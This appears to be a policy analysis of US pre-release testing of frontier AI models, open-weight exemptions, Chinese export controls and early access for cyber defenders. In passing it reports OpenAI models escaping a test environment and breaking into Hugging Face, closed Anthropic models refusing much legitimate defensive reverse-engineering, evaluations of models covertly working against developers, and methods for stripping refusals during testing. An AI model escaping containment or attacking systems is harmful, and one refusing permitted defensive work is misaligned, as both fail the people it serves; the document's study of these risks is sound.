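These facts don't show how well the NSA, a far larger organisation, can do its part, and its staffing for this work isn't public. Ferren observes that the federal government has cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially over the past year and a half, and suggests that the Treasury may have got such a prominent role because it is one of the few places with capacity left. Some of the difficulty is technical, and more money wouldn't remove it quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that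 there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only the final result can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

The centre's weakness matters more for open-weight models than for the models the framework covers, because the centre is the obvious alternative for developers who want the government to examine an open-weight model before publication. Those developers apparently couldn't count on the August framework, and companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit their models.

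### The September Accord and the months since

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

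- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that reviews the audits and sees that the company fixes any problems

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

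The Accord adds very little to the 30-day window. All four layers are inside the company or paid by it, and none gives a government tester or a software maintainer access to a model before release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI cited its commitments under the Accord when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine some unreleased OpenAI models. But it will check whether a model might covertly work against its developer, which doesn't help a bank patch its systems.

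On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. CNA's report does not mention the 30-day window, and no change to the August framework appears to have become public since October.

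The task force itself, the Super Intelligence Force, is the most likely source of one. Trump announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report, so its report is due by about 1 February 2027. Its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has talked mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes his plans for an incident-reporting process, possibly a mandatory one. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter includes considering whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government. A requirement of that kind would give nobody early access, because it would be triggered by an incident rather than a planned release.

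Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that developers must test their products before release, and that the task force is considering how the government could verify their safety claims for itself. If the task force recommends that officials verify these claims before release, they will need access to the models and time to test them. The 30-day window is the only arrangement in the order that provides both.

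## Why open-weight models were left out of the US window

Executive Order 14409 defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities, so the order would allow a window for open weights. The limit to closed models came from the framework that White House officials showed companies on 4 August 2026. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. That wording concerns the period after release, so officials could later add open models to the pre-release tests without contradicting it.

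Press accounts seemed to disagree about whose models were exempt. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models made by US companies such as Nvidia. A Bloomberg account in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, stressed that Chinese rivals' open models would escape testing. Both can be right, because a covered model has to be closed, which excludes open models from any country. According to Ramkumar's sources, a covered model also has to be American, so Chinese open models are excluded on two counts. In practice the exemption matters mainly to US developers, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer their models for NSA testing.

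### What has happened since August

The exemption may not be permanent. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on US press coverage, adds that exempt models might face review later if they achieve a breakthrough in capabilities. That trigger would work poorly for open weights, because the model that prompted the review would probably already be public.

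Nearly four months later, no extension appears to have become public. A Reuters report of 24 November, published in The Straits Times as *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, described the exemption as a win for Nvidia and other supporters of open models. A White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" such models. People familiar with the matter said President Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened to help get Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reinstated that month, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open weights. Given this strong support, the administration seems unlikely to add a review soon.

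Officials have been more active on Chinese models. In November they were considering a rule requiring US companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, while giving American open-weight developers more computing power. These proposals would change who uses a model after publication, but none would give anyone access to it beforehand.

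### The case for leaving them out

The White House hadn't commented on its reasons when Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* appeared that week, but officials' other remarks suggest that competition with China was one of them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build US open-source AI and have the rest of the world adopt it. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering many companies' models, were Chinese. If an American developer waits 30 days for government testing while a Chinese rival releases its model immediately, customers may already be building products on the rival's model when the American one comes out.

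Cairncross also told a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that open-source models have a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it got through the process. But this is an argument against regulation in general. The administration had just set up a voluntary window for closed models, apparently without expecting it to strangle innovation, and Cairncross didn't explain in those remarks why a voluntary window for open models would be worse.

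The industry made its fullest statement before the briefing, in Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed it. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers who hold the weights can control their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many independent teams can examine an open model for flaws, and that a few closed models create single points of failure.

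These are good reasons not to ban open weights, and the letter was written against a ban. They are weak reasons to oppose a wait of some weeks, because startups, universities and defenders would still get the model afterwards. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but doesn't discuss voluntary testing before release. It also favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and testing a model before release is one way to demonstrate a harm without anyone suffering it.

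A case from July 2026 supports the claim about defenders. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first asked two closed models from Anthropic to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then got useful answers from an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This shows that defenders sometimes need a model whose refusals they can control. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case doesn't show that defenders need such a model on the day its developer finishes it. If GLM-5.2 had still been in a pre-release window, Hugging Face would have been an obvious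 candidate for early access.

The burden on small developers is a better argument for the exemption. Google can easily spare the staff to arrange secure storage and negotiate with three government departments, but at a small company the same work could delay everything else. The exemption also has a disadvantage for these companies, however. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear the framework could entrench closed models that are "government-approved". An open-weight developer avoids the review but can't tell a cautious bank that the government has tested its model. Making the window optional for open-weight developers would address both problems.

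### The case for including them

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout, and critics accused it of wanting to ban open weights to protect its own business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries more about sufficiently capable open models than about closed ones, because guardrails are very hard to apply to open models, their use is hard to monitor, and the developer can't withdraw the weights.

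Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intended. He praises industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Mandatory testing would go further than the US window, which is voluntary. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that does badly on the tests.

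He also disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions instead of either side assuming the answer.

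The biological example doesn't support simply adding open weights to the existing framework, because the order provides only for cyber tests. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if its open competitors had to wait, so readers have reason to check Amodei's argument carefully. But the central premise doesn't depend on trusting him, because even the industry letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released.

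That premise makes the exemption hard to defend on security grounds. Open-weight models need time before release more than closed models do, because a later finding can't change what attackers get, yet the framework provides that time only for closed models.

Defenders of the exemption can argue that few open models would count as state-of-the-art anyway, since they still trail the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted. That is probably true for now, but it also means that including open models would burden few developers, and the rule would already be in place when an open model did meet the threshold.

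### What a US window could have done about Kimi K3

Another argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme can't reach the foreign developers who publish the most capable open models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test of this argument, and its release also prompted the industry letter. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for frontend coding, the programming of what users see on a website. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early.

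Even if the US framework had already been in force and had covered open weights, Moonshot's participation would have been voluntary. US officials could not have made it hand over the weights or delay publishing them, or chosen which defenders got the model first. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of models. Another source told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. Moonshot had even less reason to cooperate than most, because in July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused it of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and improperly distilling American models.

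A prepared testing team could have used the 11 days between the launch and the upload to try the model, as developers were already doing, and warn the owners of exposed systems. On Commey's illustrative values, an 11-day head start gives a defender about a 7% chance of deploying protection in time. That estimate is generous, since attackers could presumably use the hosted model too. Still, this kind of early warning needs no agreement with the developer, only staff ready to start work on the day of a foreign launch.

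After 27 July, the remaining options all concerned use of the models. According to Axios, the administration had earlier considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. It had also considered issuing an official warning against the models and putting their developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off unlicensed US access. Such measures affect companies that obey the law. Amodei objects to a ban on Chinese open weights for the same reason, arguing that the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

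Jurisdiction explains why the window can't cover Kimi K3, but not why it leaves out American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose developers the US government can easily reach.

A more careful version of the argument is that holding back an American model gives defenders no head start if an equally capable Chinese model is already public, because attackers will just use the Chinese one. This is correct, and it may apply to most American open models for now, since the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios. It does not hold when an American developer is about to release a model clearly more capable than any that people can already download. A window limited to that case would put American developers at little disadvantage in competition with China.

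### China's own controls

The argument from competition depends on Chinese developers remaining free to publish their models, which has become less certain. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, and one option was to bar public release. Chinese legal scholars were debating similar ideas. At a roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers: a filing process for basic open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and in principle no open release of technology that bears on national security.

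On 16 October two ministries published a draft that turns some of this into rules. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- training used at least 10^26 operations
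- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top 10 on public evaluations, which could measure performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

The parameter test currently matters most. The Chinese models trained with the most compute used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first threshold, but four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters.

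Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists AI with powerful cyber capabilities among the systems that would be completely banned from export. These capabilities include high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences or escaping a test environment. Systems that find and exploit flaws in code would need a licence.

The draft has large exceptions. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, including Kimi K3, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rules become final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Chinese developers will lose perhaps a few days if officials grant these licences to anyone who fills in a form. But if officials use the form to ask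 for tests or to refuse the most capable models, China will have a licensing system for open weights, while the United States doesn't have even a voluntary window for them.

One part of the scheme took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and the form includes a question about exports without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-sourcing. If so, Chinese developers of the largest models may already have to notify their government before publishing them.

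None of this gives an American hospital or browser maker any extra time. The draft could make cooperation with US testers harder, because a Chinese developer would probably need an export licence to hand over unpublished weights. Testers could still use the model online, since the Commerce Ministry says the controls don't cover overseas access through apps and websites. But the draft also makes limited cooperation a little more realistic, because the ministry gives the same reason for it as Washington does for its window, the danger that someone will use a capable model to attack critical infrastructure. Amodei argues that limited cooperation with China may be possible and that testing would have to be global to be effective.

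### What a review of open weights would have to test

Tech Brew suggests that open-weight models may also have been exempted because anyone can remove their safeguards, which would make a government review ineffective. This reasoning applies to a review that checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, but not to one that checks what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

Suppose testers give a model 100 exploit-writing tasks. It refuses 90 and completes four of the rest. The testers then remove the refusals, and it completes 55. For a hosted model, the first score gives some idea of what customers can get, as long as the safeguards hold. For an open-weight model only the second score is informative, because users can make the same change. A review would therefore need several steps that a test of a hosted product can omit:

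1. **Remove the refusals.** The developer can supply a version from before safety training, or the testers can fine-tune the refusals away themselves.
2. **Train the model further on the dangerous task.** Testers could use public examples of exploits, for instance, and then repeat the tests. A model that is mediocre on release may improve a lot with a modest amount of specialised training.
3. **Add tools.** Attackers will connect the model to software for scanning networks and running code, so the testers should too.
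4. **Compare it with what is already public.** The best existing open model should get the same treatment. If it scores as well, a delay achieves little.

The second step could be expensive. If a model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and an attacker used 1% as many for further training, that would be 2 × 10^23 operations. Assuming a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, this would take about 139,000 chip-hours and cost about $280,000, which a criminal group or a state could afford. Testers who wanted to finish the same training in the first ten days of a 30-day window would need about 580 chips running continuously, at a cost of roughly a third of the entire 30-day budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

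Developers may find ways to make dangerous skills harder to restore. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies", which he thinks may make open weights safer. Any such method should be tested by training the model further, and it has failed if a little further training brings the skill back.

Even a thorough review can only set a lower limit on the danger, because people who download the weights will have years to try better training methods and tools, while the testers had weeks. The testers' report should state how much further training they tried and how quickly the scores were still rising when they stopped. A model whose scores had levelled off by day 30 is safer to publish than one that was still improving, even if both had the same score that day.

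## Choosing which defenders get access first

Somebody has to choose which defenders get early access, because a developer can't give an unreleased model to every organisation that runs vulnerable software without effectively releasing it. The choice matters more for open weights, because a defender left out of the early access period can't get a head start after release.

### Criteria that conflict

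At least five things make an organisation a good candidate:

- many people depend on its systems
- its staff can use the model well
- it can ship fixes before the window closes
- it can keep the model and its findings safe from thieves
- it needs help that it can't get elsewhere

A company like Microsoft meets the first four but not the last. A rural hospital often meets only the last.

Giving a software vendor early access to a model may protect a hospital better than giving the hospital access, as long as the hospital installs the vendor's patches. Hospitals mostly run programs that other companies wrote. If a hospital uses the model to find a flaw in its patient-records system, it can report the flaw and perhaps disconnect the system, but usually only the vendor can write the patch. Vendor access doesn't help with mistakes in the hospital's own set-up, such as an old server left open to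 the internet.

Reach can outweigh the other criteria by a wide margin. Suppose one more defender can get early access. A group of volunteers maintains a code library that 50 million people depend on, but has only a 10% chance of shipping its fixes in time. A water utility serves 200,000 people and has an 80% chance. Multiplying reach by the chance of success gives an expected 5 million people protected for the library and 160,000 for the utility. These figures are invented, but the library would still rank higher if its chance of success were 1%. The calculation is weak because it counts everyone affected equally, although losing drinking water is worse than most data breaches.

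A defender's ability to ship fixes probably deserves more weight than it gets. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. By October, Anthropic and its partners had found about 135,000 flaws but released only about 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. A partner that finds flaws much faster than it can fix them builds up a list of unpatched flaws that would help attackers if they stole it.

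### When the developer chooses

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners mainly by reach. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No American water utility serves anywhere near that many, so this test favours companies and nonprofits whose code many others use. That preference is defensible because these organisations can write the patches. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so, and each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. But Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check how well they fitted the test.

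In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico describe the rules.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity check, with an answer in a few days |
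| Red Team Access | Also simulated attacks on systems the member has permission to test | Organisations only | Company verification and stronger login security; may take a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | A small group of organisations with authority to test such systems | Joint review with the US government |

The tiers include the same models but block different requests. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attack challenges, five times each. For a user outside the programme, its filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the filters blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The benchmark measures attacks, so Anthropic presumably intended the blocks in the defensive tier. An open-weight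 developer could copy these tiers during a window, but once it published the weights, everyone would have more freedom than the top tier allows.

OpenAI seems to choose more by sector and need. Ziyauddin's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Programme* reports that in May its Trusted Access for Cyber programme admitted companies such as Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA after verifying that they worked in vital sectors. OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme in September, committing $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services around the world, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A separate branch, Daybreak for America, serves local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks.

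A developer can choose defenders quickly and knows what its model can do. But it also sells to the organisations it is judging, and nobody can appeal its decision.

### When the government joins in

Under Executive Order 14409, developers and the government jointly choose trusted partners to strengthen critical infrastructure and "promote secure innovation". The second purpose is broad enough that a company could qualify without defending anything important.

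Officials can add knowledge that a developer lacks, such as which networks foreign spies are already targeting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists the chance to shape the partner networks as one practical advantage for developers that take part. Wilson Sonsini warns that the government may ask partners given access to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A small utility might find these terms harder to accept than a defence contractor would.

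Joint selection also needs a way to settle disagreements, but the order doesn't provide one. A developer could in principle ignore an official's objection to a partner because the scheme is voluntary.

### Gold Eagle and the dispute over the list

In a third arrangement, the government approves the list of defenders. People disagree about whether the United States has adopted this arrangement, and the dispute centres on a programme called Gold Eagle.

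Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order told the Treasury to form. The White House (2026) announced it in July and said it had already begun to collect reports of flaws, rank them and coordinate scans. It is also meant to reduce duplicate scanning and send defenders information on threats and fixes. The announcement doesn't mention approving access to models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that it also doesn't identify the participants, including which developers supply models and which infrastructure operators see the findings. SecurityWeek adds that the White House hasn't explained how Gold Eagle ranks flaws.

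National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the arrangement includes developers of open-source models but didn't name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). An open-weight developer might therefore be able to send flaws to Gold Eagle even though the August framework excludes its model.

Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity is a core competency of the Treasury, and that its lead role was "deeply concerning". He linked the choice of Treasury to the administration's cuts at CISA.

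The claim that the government must approve access lists comes from a CNBC report in the week of the launch. CNBC had two unnamed sources for the claim that the administration was dictating access. Quartz (2026) mentions only one source for Gold Eagle's part in this. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* described the change as already in effect, with the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now needing explicit government approval. The Greek outlet Reporter.gr was more careful and wrote that the programme could give the White House such a role.

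A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that companies still decide their timing and extent. This doesn't fully answer the claim, because a company could control its release date while officials controlled the names on its early-access list.

Under Anthropic's October rules, the government helps review the tier that Glasswing members joined, which partly supports CNBC's sources. Existing members kept the models they already used without new approval, which suggests they may need it for later models. But Anthropic shares the review with the government and appears to admit members to the two lower tiers on its own, so the government's role looks narrower than The Next Web suggested, at least for Anthropic. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. That is stronger evidence that officials sometimes control an access list.

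The order's own trusted-partner list is more obscure. In August Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know who was on it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that only invited companies had attended the briefing on the framework, and that others in the industry worried that companies left out wouldn't know enough to take part. By September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but people outside the administration were still confused about the programme. Keeping the names secret may protect partners from attackers seeking their access, but it doesn't justify hiding the criteria, which a water company would need to make its case for joining.

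### Who gets left out

Under the order, CISA should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But that provision is not linked to the 30-day window, so CISA could comply by helping them after the public release.

Money is part of their problem. StateScoop reports that Anthropic has set aside $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000. At $100,000 each, the fund would cover 150 governments, while the United States has about 90,000 local ones. Skilled staff are often scarcer than money, and a free model doesn't supply them. Axios reports that many infrastructure operators need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

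Small operators could instead get help through the companies that already look after their security. OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and security services to build its models into their tools. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on 8 October, gives access to security providers such as Palo Alto Networks, according to Investing News Network's *From Bank Back Offices to Power Grids, Frontier AI Labs Push Deeper*. Working through providers is probably the only practical way to reach thousands of small utilities within weeks, but it misses those that can't afford a provider, unless somebody subsidises the service too.

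Volunteer software maintainers are a more serious omission, because they can repair code that millions of people use. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes advanced security tools as a luxury that large organisations could afford and maintainers could not. At launch, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited maintainers to apply for access to the model through its Claude for Open Source programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's later $35 million credit fund for organisations that help maintainers secure their software.

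According to Anthropic, the open-source programme invites maintainers whose packages have at least 500 dependent repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 monthly downloads. Contributors to recognised projects such as the Linux kernel can also apply. These thresholds are sensible for code that people download from a public registry, but they could miss an old library that reaches users inside an operating system or a router, where nobody counts downloads.

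Foreign governments depend on the goodwill of American companies and officials for early access. In May a European Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered access to its cyber features and that Anthropic had been less forthcoming, according to Ziyauddin. Glasswing's expansion about three weeks later included foreign organisations, but the order gives Washington a role in selecting partners without requiring it to consider other countries. The developer of a hosted model can partly limit the harm by withholding the model from customers in countries that haven't prepared. Published weights reach attackers everywhere at once, so an open-weight window that serves only American defenders gives the rest of the world no head start.

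Many of the organisations on this list need patches more than they need a model. If Gold Eagle sent fixes to community banks promptly, the banks would benefit from the window without using the model.

### What partners gain, and who might abuse the choice

Early access also helps partners compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that advantage in the security industry used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products, and only one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage across the programme. A partner can make its products safer than its rivals' and learn to build on the model months before they do.

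A security company with early access could launch a finished product on the day its competitors first download the model. Developers could prevent this by restricting partners to finding and fixing flaws during the window, and forbidding them to build new products with the model until everyone has it. The rule would apply for only a few weeks, because the exclusive period ends when the weights are published. Excluding security companies would be a worse remedy, since they protect many customers who will never get early access themselves.

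Government involvement also creates a risk of favouritism. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reported the policy analyst Neil Chilson's warning that gaps in the order "could be used to pick winners and losers". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the voluntary framework but objected to the trusted-partner provision. Both were criticising what the order allows, not a known case of favouritism. But with secret names and no written criteria, it would be hard to tell whether officials had picked a bank because its systems were important or because its chief executive was a donor.

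Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from the public and private sectors, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. It could choose partners without selling to them or needing their votes. It would still depend on experts from the companies that want access, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest.

### Hosted access or a copy of the weights

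How many defenders can safely get early access depends on what they receive. Someone who steals a defender's login to a hosted model can misuse it until the host notices and closes the account, but no one can revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

Glasswing gave defenders hosted access through Anthropic's own service and three cloud companies. An open-weight developer can do the same before it publishes the weights. But with hosted access, defenders must send private code to somebody else's computers, and Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. An operator whose control network has no internet connection may need a copy of the model on its own machines.

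Suppose each recipient of a copy has a 0.5% chance of leaking it during the window, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995^*n*

If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 recipients and 92% with 500. Both the 0.5% and the independence are assumptions. Later recipients would probably have weaker security than the first ones, which would make the risk grow faster. For 500 organisations to carry the same overall risk as 50, each would have to be about ten times less likely to leak.

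For open weights, a leak does less harm than these percentages suggest, because the developer was going to publish anyway. Defenders lose only the rest of their head start. Assume a 60-day window in which each recipient's 0.5% risk of a leak is spread evenly and any leak reaches attackers immediately.

| Who holds a copy | Chance of at least one leak | Average head start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 recipients from day 0 | 22% | 53 days |
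| 500 recipients from day 0 | 92% | 22 days |
| 50 from day 0, and 450 more from day 40 | 63% | 48 days |

Admitting the larger group late shortens the average head start by about five days, compared with 31 if it is admitted at the beginning. This is a reason to give copies first to the organisations that write patches, and later to those that mainly install them. Most of the second group could manage with hosted access instead of a copy.

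### Proposals for differential access

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a model than others get. IAPS lets the developer decide the level of access, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) focuses on government defenders and proposes a standing route for them to receive each new model before or near its release without repeating the approval process.

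The think tank would keep the first group small, limiting it to vetted teams inside agencies such as CISA, the NSA and the FBI and, in some cases, private infrastructure operators. Giving the whole government access would expose unreleased models to theft and slow procurement. Some teams would use the developer's servers, while more sensitive work would take place in secure enclaves or on classified networks. The enclaves and networks would protect the government's findings as well as the model, since an attacker could use a list of unpatched flaws to choose targets.

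Government agencies don't maintain the browsers and operating systems that most people use. If officials find a flaw in one, they have to pass it to the company that can fix it, and every day this takes leaves one less day to fix the flaw before the model is released. Giving agencies access first makes more sense for the government's own networks, where the same agency can often find a problem and fix it. For widely used software, the makers should get access at the same time as the agencies.

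A small group doesn't guarantee secrecy either. The think tank itself cites reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a vendor's systems. This is more an argument for hosted access, where the developer can shut out an intruder, than against differential access.

Others want defenders to get access during emergencies as well as through a list chosen in advance. An open letter from more than 100 companies, covered in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), asked developers to give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents. A hospital under attack would then get help even if it wasn't on the list. But the help would come after the attackers had broken in, so this can only supplement early access.

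All of these proposals work better if developers select defenders before there is a model to share. Anthropic's checks for Red Team Access may take a few weeks. If a developer started a three-week review on the first day of a 30-day window, an approved defender would have nine days left. Under Commey's illustrative values, the defender's chance of deploying protection in time would fall from 18% to about 6%. An open-weight developer would therefore need a list of vetted defenders, with working accounts, before the window opened.

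## What defenders can do before the weights are public

A defender with a working account on the first day of a window has to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines before it closes. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others, so early access can uncover many flaws while providing very little protection.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library that billions of devices use for encryption. One of its jobs is to check certificates, the digital documents that prove a website belongs to the bank or email provider it appears to belong to. In its Project Glasswing update of 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to forge them. A fake bank website would have looked genuine to its visitors.

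AI saves defenders the most time on finding flaws. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, says that reading source code for flaws was slow work that depended on a few experts, and that computers couldn't do it at all until recently. Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites and took part in Glasswing, now usually has about fifty AI agents searching at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one part of the code (Cloudflare, 2026).

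Somebody then has to check that the flaw is real. Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the wolfSSL flaw, which is strong evidence. Cloudflare has a second agent try to disprove the first one's findings. But people still have to judge whether a flaw matters, and models are less reliable at that. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recounts that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and could confirm only one as a vulnerability. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Inflated ratings waste time because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

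Fixing vulnerabilities is slower than finding them. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a draft patch with its report if its tools have produced one, and offers to help the maintainer finish it. These drafts need careful checking. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. Developers catch such mistakes with regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. If those tests take a day, developers can't release a safe patch in two hours, even with a faster model.

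Anthropic reported in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, so the true figure is probably higher. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly because they need more time to design fixes.

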